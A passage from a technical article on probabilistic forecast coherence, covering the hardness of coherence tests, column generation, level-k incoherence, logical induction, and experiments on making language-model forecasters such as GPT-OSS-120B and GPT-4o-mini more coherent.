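### Why approximation is hard too

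Even a rough measure of incoherence is also NP-hard to compute in the worst case. A rough measure might be enough for a tester, since a few hundredths of incoherence rarely matter. This hardness result is derived from Johan Håstad's theorem about 3-SAT and is not a published result about forecasts.

With three basic events, there are eight clauses that join each event or its negation with "or", such as "A or B or C" and "A or B or not C". Every world makes exactly one of the eight false. A forecaster who gives all eight a probability of 1 is therefore incoherent, although any seven of the forecasts are coherent together. A bettor who sells the forecaster an eighth of a ticket on each clause takes in 1, pays out 7/8 and keeps 1/8 in every world.

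If each clause involves three different events and every forecast is 1, there is always a coherent list of forecasts within 1/8, measured by the largest change to any forecast. Deciding each basic event by a separate fair coin toss makes every such clause true with probability 7/8, so forecasting 7/8 for every clause is coherent.

Håstad proved that, for any small positive ε, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas for which some world makes every clause true from formulas for which no world makes more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses true. As before, every clause gets a forecast of 1.

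1. If some world makes every clause true, the forecasts are coherent and their distance from the coherent set is zero.
2. If no world makes more than a fraction 7/8 + ε true, the clauses' probabilities average at most 7/8 + ε under any distribution. At least one clause has a probability no higher than that average, so the distance is at least 1/8 − ε.
3. A test that could tell a distance of zero from one of 1/8 − ε would therefore distinguish Håstad's two kinds of formula.

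So no polynomial-time method can always estimate the guaranteed profit to within 0.06, unless P = NP (every problem in NP has a polynomial-time solution). This doesn't require forecasts of exactly 1. If every clause gets 0.99, the distance is at most 0.01 for the first kind of formula and at least 0.115 − ε for the second.

Repairing forecasts is hard for the same reason. Suppose a fast program always returned a coherent list, and moved no forecast by more than 0.12 when the original list was already coherent. Running it on forecasts of 1 and measuring how far they moved would distinguish the two kinds of formula. For clauses like these, no fast repair is guaranteed to stay appreciably closer to the original forecasts than the coin-toss list, which ignores them.

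The undetected incoherence can also worsen the forecasts' Brier score. When the clauses' probabilities average at most 7/8 + ε, the mean squared gap between the forecasts and any coherent list is at least (1/8 − ε)², or about 0.016 for small ε. At least that much of the forecasts' Brier score is then avoidable, and no fast test can reliably distinguish these forecasts from ones with no avoidable score.

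A related task is to find the lowest and highest probabilities that coherent forecasts allow for a new event. Even with no earlier forecasts, the highest probability for a formula is 1 if some world makes it true and 0 if none does, so estimating it with an error below 0.5 would solve ordinary satisfiability. Preto and colleagues prove a similar result for their games: unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can achieve arbitrarily small errors. They also show that a coherence test is enough to find the limits by repeated halving. The first test checks whether a probability of at least 0.5 would be coherent, the next uses 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and ten tests narrow each limit to within 0.001.

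### What these results leave open

NP-hardness limits methods that have to work on every possible input, but it doesn't prevent a forecaster from being coherent. If no rules connect the basic events, a program can store a thousand worlds and answer every question with the fraction of those worlds in which the event is true. Its forecasts will always be coherent, and each takes little time to compute. This program is a counterexample to Dragonevskiy's argument that any bounded agent can be coherent only up to some level because full coherence is NP-complete to verify. The hard tasks are checking or repairing probabilities from another source, and finding worlds that satisfy complicated rules. A forecaster that has to be accurate as well as coherent may face both.

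The theorems also describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so they matter little for a small panel of questions. The 14 events that Andrews and Sarkar ask about have only four worlds, so one small linear program is enough to check a set of forecasts for coherence. Twenty unrelated basic events have about a million worlds, which ordinary software can still handle.

Larger sets can be easy to check if the events have a simple structure. Fifty questions about whether a price will end the year above 50 different levels have only 51 worlds, because ending above one level means ending above every lower one. Chains of questions can be easy to check even when they have many worlds. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability that inflation will exceed 3 percent in each of the next 60 months and, for each pair of neighbouring months, the probability that it will do so in both. There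 are 2⁶⁰ worlds, but checking the conjunction rule once for each of the 59 pairs is enough to tell whether the forecasts are coherent. If a pair passes, its three forecasts determine a distribution over those two months. If every pair passes, drawing an outcome for the first month, and then for each later month given the one before it, produces a distribution over all 60 months that matches every forecast.

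This works for radio stations in a line but not in a ring. If the five stations stood in a line, forecasts of 0.45 for each would be coherent, because the first, third and fifth could broadcast together with probability 0.45, the second and fourth with probability 0.45, and none with probability 0.1. In the ring, the first and fifth stations are neighbours and cannot broadcast together, so that distribution is not allowed.

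### Searching for worlds one at a time

Since n + 1 worlds are enough to prove coherence, a solver can look for useful worlds instead of listing them all. In this method, called column generation, a linear program finds the best stakes against the worlds listed so far, and a search then looks for a world in which those stakes do worse than in any listed world. The solver adds any such world to the list and repeats both steps until the search finds none, at which point it has the guaranteed profit.

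The table shows this procedure applied to forecasts of 0.6 for rain in Boston, 0.7 for rain in New York and 0.2 for rain in both cities, starting with only two worlds.

| Round | Worlds listed | Best stakes | Profit in the listed worlds | Worst world found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain in both, rain in neither | Sell 1/2 on New York, buy 1/2 on "both" | 0.25 | New York only (loses 0.25) |
| 2 | Also New York only | Sell 1/2 on Boston, buy 1/2 on "both" | 0.20 | Boston only (loses 0.30) |
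| 3 | Also Boston only | Sell 1/3 on each city, buy 1/3 on "both" | 0.033 | None worse |

Here the solver eventually lists all four worlds, but on large problems it may need only a tiny fraction of them. It can also stop early, because the profit the bettor can guarantee across the listed worlds never rises as the list grows. Each new world is another outcome in which the bets could do worse. A tester with a tolerance of 0.01 can therefore accept the forecasts as soon as that profit falls below 0.01.

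Finger describes a version that only determines whether the forecasts are coherent. It first creates a new basic event to stand for each uncertain formula, so that probabilities apply only to basic events and all the logical rules are certain. In each round, it converts the search for a useful world into an ordinary satisfiability problem and passes it to a SAT solver. One could also convert the whole of PSAT into a single satisfiability problem, but the number of variables grows cubically, which Finger considers too inefficient.

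The search is NP-hard in general, so column generation can still be slow. Finger and De Bona tested solvers on random problems in 2011. The solvers were fast when there were few logical rules for each basic event, because almost every set of probabilities was coherent and a distribution was easy to find. They were also fast when there were many rules, because almost every set was incoherent and this was easy to prove. The hardest problems were in between, where coherent and incoherent sets were both common. Other researchers had found a similar pattern for ordinary satisfiability. Questions about elections or share prices are not random formulas, so these experiments don't predict how long a solver would take on a real panel.

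A prediction market that takes bets on many linked events needs coherent prices to avoid Dutch books. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* proves that exact prices for the logarithmic market maker are #P-hard to compute, or at least as hard as counting the worlds that satisfy a formula. This holds even when the market severely restricts what people can bet on.

Kroer and colleagues nevertheless made such a market work in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, using bets on the 2010 US college basketball tournament, whose 63 games have 2⁶³ possible sets of results. Their method projects the market's prices onto the coherent set, using the distance that matches the market maker. It starts from a coherent list. At each step, an integer program (a linear program whose variables must be whole numbers) finds the world that lies furthest in the direction of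 improvement, and the method moves the list part of the way towards that world. Every list it produces is a weighted average of worlds, so the prices are coherent even if the method stops early. The projected prices were also more accurate. However, tournament rules are very regular, and a collection of unrelated news questions might be harder for the integer program.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

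NP-hardness doesn't establish how slow a coherence test must be. Until October 2026, computer scientists could derive a lower bound by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with k variables needs at least 2 to the power ck steps on some inputs. Since 3-SAT is PSAT with every probability set to 1, the same lower bound applied to coherence tests.

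AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input, with a proof formalised in the proof checker Lean. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, whose exponent is proportional to k × log log k/√(log k), which grows slightly more slowly than k. Both algorithms also count the solutions.

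When three-variable clauses all have a probability of 1, testing their coherence is 3-SAT, so the new algorithms refute the exponential lower bound. For general probabilities, the bound is no longer supported, but the algorithms don't refute it. Fortnow makes the same distinction about other problems, where a consequence of the hypothesis can still be true even though the hypothesis is false. NP-hardness never depended on the hypothesis, and whether P equals NP is still an open question.

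In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recommend replacing the old assumption with a weaker one, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. For formulas of total length L, it rules out any satisfiability algorithm whose running time has an exponent of L to a fixed power below 1, such as L^0.99. The new algorithms are consistent with this because their exponent, L/√(log L), eventually exceeds any such power. Like the old bound, this one also applies to coherence tests, because setting every probability to 1 turns a coherence test into a satisfiability test.

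The new algorithms don't automatically make coherence tests faster. The obvious way to use them is to convert PSAT into satisfiability, which increases the number of variables cubically and outweighs their small saving in the exponent. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that, for a similar reason, they don't help with the Travelling Salesman problem.

We can, however, derive a limited speed-up for estimating the guaranteed profit to within a fixed error ε. Let L be the total length of the formulas for all n events.

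1. A program splits one unit of stake among the forecasts, finds a world in which those stakes do about as badly as possible, and then shifts stake towards bets that would have won in the worlds found so far. By a standard result about this "multiplicative weights" method, a number of rounds proportional to log n/ε² is enough. The average of the worlds found is then a coherent list, and its distance from the forecasts exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most ε.
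2. Round the stakes to multiples of ε/n, which adds only an error proportional to ε. Finding a bad world then means making as many statements as possible true in a list of roughly n/ε copies of the events and their negations.
3. A logic circuit can evaluate the formulas, count the true copies and compare the count with a target, using a number of gates proportional to L + n/ε. Giving each gate's output its own variable turns the circuit into a 3-SAT problem of proportional size.
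4. The new algorithms solve that problem in a time whose exponent grows more slowly than L. Repeating this for different targets, and then fixing the basic events one by one, finds the world.

The exponent for the whole procedure therefore also grows more slowly than L. But listing all the worlds takes about 2ᵏ steps, and L is larger than k if events appear in several formulas, so the procedure is faster than listing only when each basic event appears in very few formulas. *Accumulating Pruning Constraints* (2026) reports the same limitation for Max 2-SAT, the problem of making as many two-part clauses true as possible. The new algorithm for that problem beats exhaustive search only if variables appear in at most about √(log k) clauses on average. The derivation also doesn't cover exact tests, because exact stakes may need many more digits and therefore a much larger circuit.

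If the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, the estimate can't be computed much faster than this. Brunner and colleagues show that the hypothesis implies nearly the same lower bound on the time needed to distinguish formulas that some world satisfies from formulas in which every world fails at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. Assigning a forecast of 1 to every clause turns that gap into a gap in distance, as in the argument from Håstad's theorem.

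None of this changes what a tester can compute today. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026) improves Anthropic's method in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* and compares it with the best earlier ones. Even when a formula has only as many clauses as variables, the improved method becomes faster only at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

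## Coherence that limited computation can reach

Testing full coherence is NP-hard, so researchers have proposed weaker standards. One lets the bettor combine only a few forecasts at a time. Another, for forecasters that keep computing, requires that they learn logical patterns as they compute and that their probabilities eventually become coherent.

### Limiting the size of the groups

Dragonevskiy restricts the bettor to permitted groups of at most k events. The level-k incoherence of a list of forecasts is the largest guaranteed profit, per unit staked, from bets within one of these groups. At level 2, each group is either an event and its negation or two wordings of one question. Level 3 adds groups such as "A", "B" and "A and B". A tester can also permit every group of k events, as in the examples below.

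Dragonevskiy's "ladder theorem" has three parts.

1. **Profit equals distance.** Level-k incoherence is the largest distance, over all permitted groups, between a group's forecasts and the nearest coherent forecasts for that group. This is the earlier equality between guaranteed profit and largest-coordinate distance, applied to each group separately.
2. **The score never falls as k rises.** A bettor at level k + 1 may still use every group from level k. Once the whole list counts as a permitted group, the score equals the full guaranteed profit.
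3. **For a fixed k, the computation takes polynomial time.** A list of n forecasts has fewer than nᵏ groups of size k, and the events in each group have at most 2ᵏ combinations of true and false, so every linear program is small.

The third part holds only if the tester already knows which combinations are possible within each group. Finding those combinations can be hard even at level 1. A forecast of 0.5 for one long formula is incoherent if no world makes the formula true, and checking whether any does is a satisfiability problem. Dragonevskiy's experiments avoid this by generating each group from a rule whose worlds are known in advance.

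Polynomial time can also be long. A list of 100 forecasts has 161,700 groups of three and about 1.2 billion groups of six.

### A fault that small groups miss

Suppose a forecaster gives each of three ships a probability of 0.5 of being in port at noon, and gives each pair a probability of 0 of being there together. The forecasts for any two ships are coherent, because one ship could be in port exactly when the other is not. But the forecasts for all three are incoherent, because if no two ships can be in port together, the three probabilities can add up to at most 1, and here they add up to 1.5.

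Any five of the six forecasts are coherent. Without the forecast for "A and B", ships A and B could be in port together half the time and C the other half. Without the forecast for A, ship A could always be out of port. The level-k incoherence is therefore zero up to level 5.

At level 6, the bettor sells a sixth of a ticket on each ship and buys a sixth of a ticket on each pair. The sales bring in 3/12, and the pair tickets cost nothing.

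| Ships in port | Pays out on ships | Collects on pairs | Final profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3/12 |
| One | 2/12 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Two | 4/12 | 2/12 | 1/12 |
| Three | 6/12 | 6/12 | 3/12 |

The guaranteed profit is 1/12, or about 0.083. No other bets can guarantee more, because there is a coherent list that differs from the forecasts by exactly 1/12 in every entry. That list gives 5/12 to each ship and 1/12 to each pair. It comes from assigning probability 1/4 to each ship being in port alone and 1/12 to each pair being there without the third.

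*MAP estimation via agreement on (hyper)trees* uses the same numbers in a problem about finding the best values for linked variables. Suppose each pair of ships scores a point when exactly one of the two is in port. The forecasts imply a score of three, but no world scores more than two, because at least two of the three ships must be in port together or away together.

Asking extra questions can make a fault like this detectable in smaller groups of questions. For example, the tester could also ask about "A or B" and about "C and (A or B)".

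- The forecasts for A, B and "A and B" require "A or B" to have a probability of 1.
- Since C has a probability of 0.5, "C and (A or B)" must then have a probability of at least 0.5.
- But that event happens only if C is in port with A or with B. Both pairs have a probability of 0, so it must have a probability of 0 too.

Whatever the forecaster answers, at least one of these three groups will fail, with a guaranteed profit of 0.05 or more. Each group has at most four forecasts.

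### The link to Sherali–Adams relaxations

The ladder builds on a method that Sherali and Adams published in 1990 for approximating hard problems with linear programs. *Local consistency as a reduction between constraint satisfaction problems* (2023) describes level k as a search for a probability distribution over each set of at most k variables, where the distributions must agree wherever the sets overlap. They need not come from a single distribution over all the variables.

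Each level allows fewer lists of probabilities than the one before. *Convergence Rates of Smooth Message Passing with Rounding in Entropy-Regularized MAP Inference* (2019) describes the levels as nested shapes that shrink to the coherent set when the level, k, reaches the number of variables, n. According to *Lower bounds for CSP refutation by SDP hierarchies* (2016), the time needed to check level k rises quickly, as n raised to a power proportional to k.

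Levels in the Sherali–Adams hierarchy are numbered by how many basic events are checked together, and levels in Dragonevskiy's ladder by how many forecasts are. The forecasts about the three ships pass at Sherali–Adams level 2 and fail at level 3, which covers all three ships, but they fail only at level 6 of Dragonevskiy's ladder. Even on groups of the same basic events, Sherali–Adams can be stricter, because its local distributions must agree even about combinations that nobody forecast.

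### What a passed test leaves open

If a group fails, the whole list is at least as incoherent as that group, but passing at level k doesn't usefully limit how incoherent the whole list can be. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 1 to every clause in a long random 3-SAT problem. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that in almost all large random problems of this kind, any sufficiently small fraction of the clauses can be true together. The forecasts therefore pass at every level up to that size. But with enough clauses per basic event, no world makes much more than 7/8 of the clauses true, so the whole list is nearly 1/8 away from coherence.

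Low incoherence within small groups of forecasts also limits incoherence along some long chains of reasoning. The doubt about a claim is one minus its forecast. Coherence requires the doubt about a conclusion to be at most the sum of the doubts about its premises. If level-3 incoherence is at most 0.002, the doubt about a conclusion drawn from two premises can exceed that sum by at most 0.006, because the bettor divides the stake among three forecasts. Suppose an argument starts from a claim with a forecast of 0.98 and takes ten steps, each adding a premise with a forecast of 0.99. The doubt about the final conclusion is then at most 0.02 + 10 × (0.01 + 0.006) = 0.18, so its forecast is at least 0.82.

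Dragonevskiy adds that overconfidence in a derived claim also creates a Dutch book, but the forecasts for the premises aren't enough to show this. A conclusion can be true for other reasons, so a coherent forecaster can give it a far higher probability than the premises used to derive it.

### Partial repair still reduces error

Projecting incoherent forecasts onto the coherent set lowers their total squared error in every world. Dragonevskiy extends this result to any closed convex set K that contains all the worlds. The lists that pass every check at level k form such a set. Let p be a list outside K and r the nearest list in K. The earlier proof still works, because a short step from r towards any world stays inside K and so can't end closer to p than r is. Replacing p with r therefore lowers the total squared error by at least |p − r|² in every world, even if r is still incoherent. K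 also contains every coherent list, including the correct probabilities, so r is closer to the correct probabilities than p is.

Repairing pairs doesn't change forecasts of 0.5 for each ship, because every pair already passes. If the forecaster instead gives 0.6 to each ship and 0 to each pair, every pair fails, because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 1. The nearest list that passes all three pair checks gives 0.52 to each ship and 0.04 to each pair. Full projection gives 0.467 to each ship and 0.133 to each pair.

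| Ships in port | Total squared error before | After repairing pairs | After full projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.080 | 0.816 | 0.707 |
| One | 0.880 | 0.776 | 0.773 |
| Two | 1.680 | 1.656 | 1.573 |
| Three | 3.480 | 3.456 | 3.107 |

Repairing the pairs guarantees an improvement of 0.024, compared with 0.107 for full projection, and reduces the guaranteed profit on all six forecasts from 0.133 to 0.073. Someone with more computing time can then project the result again at a higher level, which can't increase the error in any world.

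Level-k incoherence can serve as a specification for a deployed forecaster. The operator would publish the events, the elicitation method, the permitted groups and a limit on the profit, and anyone could check the recorded answers against that specification. Dragonevskiy also proposes checking an individual answer against closely related questions, and having the system abstain if some combination of bets guarantees a profit. Neither check protects a user who combines more than k forecasts or asks about events outside the list.

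### Why coherence in the limit is too weak

All these checks work only if somebody knows how the events are related, but a forecaster may not have worked that out. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A coherent forecaster must give this claim a probability of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might sensibly say 10 percent, but that is incoherent whether the claim is true or false.

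One response to limited computation is to let the probabilities change as the forecaster computes for longer, and to require only that they converge to coherent values. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, explain why this requirement is too weak. Suppose a slow program will eventually print either 0 or 1. A forecaster could give 100 percent to both results until the program finishes, then switch to the correct probabilities. Its forecasts would meet the requirement, but they would be useless until the program finished, and by then the result would already be known.

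Their remedy, inductive coherence, concerns infinite lists of sentences for which a program can produce the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. It has three conditions.

- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
- If each sentence in a list provably implies the next, the probability given to the nth sentence at stage n converges.
- If there is a proof, for every n, that exactly one of the nth sentences in three lists is true, their probabilities at stage n tend towards a total of 1. The proof need not show which one.

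The forecaster must assign a probability to the nth sentence by stage n, even if the shortest proof would take far longer to find. For example, if one list contains only theorems and the other two contain only contradictions, the contradictions' probabilities tend to 0, so by the third condition the theorems' probabilities must tend to 1. The forecaster must therefore learn to recognise the theorems from their pattern before it can prove them individually.

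The paper gives an algorithm that meets all three conditions. The algorithm samples random programs that print sentences and accepts a program's output if a limited search finds no contradiction with what it has already accepted. A sentence's probability is the chance that this process accepts it. But inductive coherence doesn't require a forecaster to assign 10 percent probability to a distant digit of π being a 7, even when no fast method can do better.

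### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* replaces the three conditions with a single rule about betting. Each day, the forecaster sets a price for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 otherwise. A slow theorem prover outputs more proofs each day.

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy specifies how many shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices so far. Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that is compatible with the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and with everything proved by that day. A trader exploits the prices if the value of its holdings, over all days and all these assignments, has a lower bound but no upper bound. Prices form a logical inductor if no such trader exploits them.

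Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited amount before the proof appears and gains 0.5 a day from then on, so the prices can be exploited. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If "A or B" is provable, a share of A and a share of B are together worth at least 1. A trader who can keep buying A at 0.2 and B at 0.3 will exploit the prices, even if neither sentence is ever proved.

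This is weaker than ruling out Dutch books. The forecaster may lose any finite amount to a trader, provided the losses eventually stop growing.

Strategies must be continuous because some sentences refer to their own prices. Consider the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 0.5". If traders could buy at every price below 0.5 and sell at every other price, no price would balance their trades. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must make no trade at some price in between. For an endless series of such sentences, one per day, a logical inductor's prices converge to 0.5.

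### Building a logical inductor

The construction combines all the traders into one and then sets prices that the combined trader can't beat.

1. **List the traders.** A program can list every polynomial-time trader. The kth one joins on day k, so the algorithm handles only finitely many each day.
2. **Limit their losses.** The algorithm makes a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget b, and scales down its trades so that it can never lose more than b. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 2 to the power −(k + b). The weighted budgets add up to 2, so the combined trader can never lose more than 2.
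3. **Set the prices.** Imagine raising the price of every sentence the combined trader would buy and lowering the price of every sentence it would sell. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some list of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the trader buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the trader's profit on day n is at most 2 to the power −n in every world.

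The combined trader's total profit therefore stays below 1. If any trader on the list could exploit the prices, the combined trader would get a fixed share of that trader's unlimited gains and lose at most 2 on everything else. The combined trader's profit would then be unlimited, which contradicts step 3, so no trader on the list can exploit the prices.

### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices converge and are coherent in the limit. If a price kept moving between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

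The prices also become accurate on patterns before the theorem prover reaches the individual cases. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The forecaster learns to assign probability near 1 to "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" by day n, however long that run would take. Its probabilities for the three separate results also approach a total of 1, even while it can't tell which will occur. The same holds for any linear rule connecting a bounded number of sentences, if a program can write out the instances in polynomial time.

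Logical induction also fills the gap left by inductive coherence. If no fast method can predict a series of distant digits of π, the probability it assigns to the next digit in the series being a 7 tends to 10 percent.

### No useful deadline

These guarantees don't limit how long the prices take to become reasonable. If someone sets every price on day 23 to zero, or corrupts the prices on any other finite number of days, the full sequence of prices still satisfies the criterion. A logical inductor can therefore be wildly incoherent on any particular day.

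No program can calculate, for every sentence and margin, a deadline after which the price must stay above 1 minus the margin if the sentence is provable. If one could, another program could search for a proof of the sentence and, at the same time, for a margin at which its price misses the deadline. The price of an unprovable sentence converges to something below 1, so it would eventually miss the deadline for some small margin. One of the two searches would therefore always succeed, and the program could decide whether any sentence is provable, which is impossible for a theory that can describe all computations.

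The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it finds prices by brute-force search and checks them against every assignment of true and false to the sentences being traded. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its runtime as "abysmal" and say that they don't intend logical inductors for practical use. Users also can't direct the algorithm's computation towards a particular question.

No test of a deployed forecaster can show whether it satisfies the criterion, because any finite record of answers is consistent with both meeting it and failing it. A language model with fixed weights that answers each question in a separate session also has no sequence of prices to improve from day to day. Developers can still borrow the design, in which many small traders have access to the combined prices and each corrects one kind of error. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest trying it in a limited subject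 with very fast traders and approximate prices. They add that the basic events could be observations, such as the bits of a webcam image, instead of mathematical claims. Whether such a system would learn to respect logical patterns is an open empirical question. Developers would have to investigate it with finite tests, such as measuring level-k incoherence on new questions.

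## Asking jointly and reconciling answers

A forecaster that answers each question in a separate session can't check its answers against one another. Developers can work around this without changing the forecasting model by putting linked questions into one prompt, averaging repeated answers, or passing the answers to a second program that reconciles them.

### One prompt for all the events

Andrews and Sarkar tried three ways of grouping their 14 events about a share's next-day return, again with GPT-OSS-120B. In each prompt, they showed the model the usual 60 past returns, listed the events in random order and asked for a probability for each.

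When a prompt paired an event with its complement, the guaranteed profit fell significantly. When it paired two events that didn't imply one another, the profit rose significantly, perhaps because the second event was a distraction, like the remark about coffee. When all 14 events appeared together, the profit fell almost to zero, about what rounding would produce.

Asking about each event together with its complement removes only part of the incoherence. The probabilities of the four possible ranges add up to 1, so only three of them can vary freely, and coherent forecasts for the 14 events must satisfy 11 independent equations. Seven of these require the forecasts for an event and its complement to add up to 1, and a model can satisfy them when it sees both events. The other four connect events in different prompts: the forecasts for the four ranges must add up to 1, and the forecast for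 each of three two-range events must equal the sum of the forecasts for its two ranges.

When a prompt lists all 14 events, a model can choose probabilities for the four ranges and add them to get the rest. This makes the forecasts coherent but not necessarily better, and Andrews and Sarkar don't report whether joint prompts improved accuracy.

Joint prompting takes less compute, because one prompt replaces 14 and the share's history is sent only once. But it requires someone to have all the questions at the same time, and Andrews and Sarkar don't expect ordinary users to ask this way. If there are only a few worlds, a service could instead ask once for the probability of each world, rescale the answers to add up to 1, and store them. It could then answer any user's later questions about the same return by adding the stored probabilities.

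### Averaging repeated answers

Averaging several runs can't make forecasts more incoherent than the runs are on average. Suppose one run is a distance d₁ from a coherent list c₁, and another is d₂ from a coherent list c₂. The average of c₁ and c₂ is also coherent, because the coherent set is convex. The average of the two runs is at most (d₁ + d₂)/2 from the average of c₁ and c₂.

A similar argument applies to accuracy. For any set of forecasts of one event, the average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. If two runs give 0.2 and 0.6 and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. The mean forecast of 0.4 has a squared error of 0.36, and the difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts. The difference is the same if the event doesn't happen.

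The benefit therefore depends on how much the runs vary. For GPT-OSS-120B, averaging five answers reduced incoherence only modestly, because 95 percent of the answers were identical in all five runs. Forecasters that search the web vary much more, since each run can find different articles. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that runs ten such searches for each question. On one set of ForecastBench questions, a randomly chosen run had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the mean of ten runs had a score of 0.1140. By the identity above, individual runs typically differed from the mean by about 6 percentage points.

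Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search, which lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1417. That drop implies a typical spread of about 10 percentage points between runs. Averaging also cut the mean squared error by 76 percent on complements, but by only 21 percent on partitions with three or more parts.

These figures can roughly separate noise from persistent incoherence, because averaging ten runs divides the noise variance by ten and leaves the persistent part unchanged. For complements, the squared error fell from 0.0468 to 0.0112, which implies that noise caused about 85 percent of the original error. For partitions, it fell from 0.2237 to 0.1763, which puts the share due to noise at only about 24 percent. Even averaged over unlimited runs, the forecasts for a partition would typically sum to about 0.41 above or below 1.

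### Patching one answer at a time

ArbitrageForecaster, a program that Paleka and colleagues built around GPT-4o-mini, takes one question at a time and writes its own related questions. It is one of several attempts to repair answers after a model gives them; Dragonevskiy cites other attempts from 2021 and 2022. The program follows these steps.

1. Ask the model the user's question, and give the answer a weight of 1.
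2. Choose a check, write the related questions it needs, and ask the model each of them separately.
3. Treat all the answers as market prices and find the coherent prices that guarantee an arbitrage trader the largest profit. The new price of the user's question becomes the running answer.
4. Increase the weight of the running answer by the number of related questions just used. Repeat from step 2 for the next check, then return the running answer.

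Suppose the model gives 0.5 to the user's question and 0.6 to a paraphrase. The trader's price is the average of the two in log-odds, 0.551, which now has a weight of 2. If the model then gives 0.3 to the negation, which implies 0.7 for the original question, the weighted average is 0.603. Without the weights, the answer to the negation would count as much as the first two answers combined, and the result would be 0.628.

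The patched answers can still contradict one another. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. A user who asks the first version gets the average of 0.5 and 0.6, which is 0.551. If a user asks the second version, the program paraphrases it and averages 0.6 and 0.7 to get 0.652. The two answers are still about 0.1 apart, and the trader's profit from them has risen slightly, from 0.0102 to 0.0107.

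Running the program on its own output can make the answers more consistent. After a second pass, the answer to the first question combines 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. Each further pass brings in one more paraphrase, so neighbouring answers share more of their inputs. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the log-odds of successive paraphrases approach a limit, the patched answers become consistent as the number of passes grows. But if every paraphrase shifts the log-odds by the same amount, as in 0.5, 0.6, 0.69 and 0.77, no number of passes will close the gap between neighbouring answers.

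Negation is easier because negating "not A" gives A again. If the model gives the double negative the same probability as the original question, the patched answers to A and "not A" use the same two forecasts and add up to 1.

The next table shows how often GPT-4o-mini failed each check on questions from news articles, before and after four rounds of patching. For negation and paraphrase, the rounds repeatedly ran the program on its own output. For ExpEvidence, which computes a probability from two conditional forecasts, each round added a new related event.

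| Check | Unpatched | Patched with Negation | Patched with Paraphrase | Patched with ExpEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 44% | 53% |
| Paraphrase | 27% | 17% | 3% | 18% |
| ExpEvidence | 27% | 25% | 28% | 20% |
| Consequence | 10% | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| And | 20% | 65% | 12% | 5% |
| Or | 13% | 4% | 9% | 9% |
| AndOr | 38% | 66% | 39% | 35% |
| But | 75% | 91% | 79% | 68% |
| Cond | 88% | 96% | 95% | 87% |
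| CondCond | 85% | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| *Average arbitrage profit* | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| *Brier score* | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Each patch reduced failures on its own check, but the side effects differed. Patching with negation more than tripled failures on the And check and made the forecasts less accurate. Patching with negation and paraphrase together cut failures to 6 percent on the negation check and 2 percent on the paraphrase check, but raised failures on the Cond check to 98 percent and the Brier score to 0.202.

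Patching with ExpEvidence worked much better. The average profit fell on all ten checks, although more negation pairs crossed the failure threshold. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came in the first round. Paleka and colleagues had predicted that this check would bring a broad improvement, but they don't consider the evidence clear. The benefit may have come mostly from averaging, since both this patch and the paraphrase patch mix in another estimate of the same probability.

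Using the negated question also mixes in a second estimate, which may be worse than the first. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their complements, even though the answer to either question determines the other. A patch that weights both forecasts equally can pass the complement's errors on to the original. The projection theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that the pair's total score won't get worse.

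The experiments used only these three checks because of cost. Using all ten would take 49 model calls per question, or about 2 cents with GPT-4o-mini at the time. Each further pass multiplies the calls by 49, so four passes would cost about $2,500 per question. Repeated passes with conditional checks would also produce questions of the form "A given (B given C)", which have no meaning in standard probability theory.

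### Reconciling forecasts with their reasons

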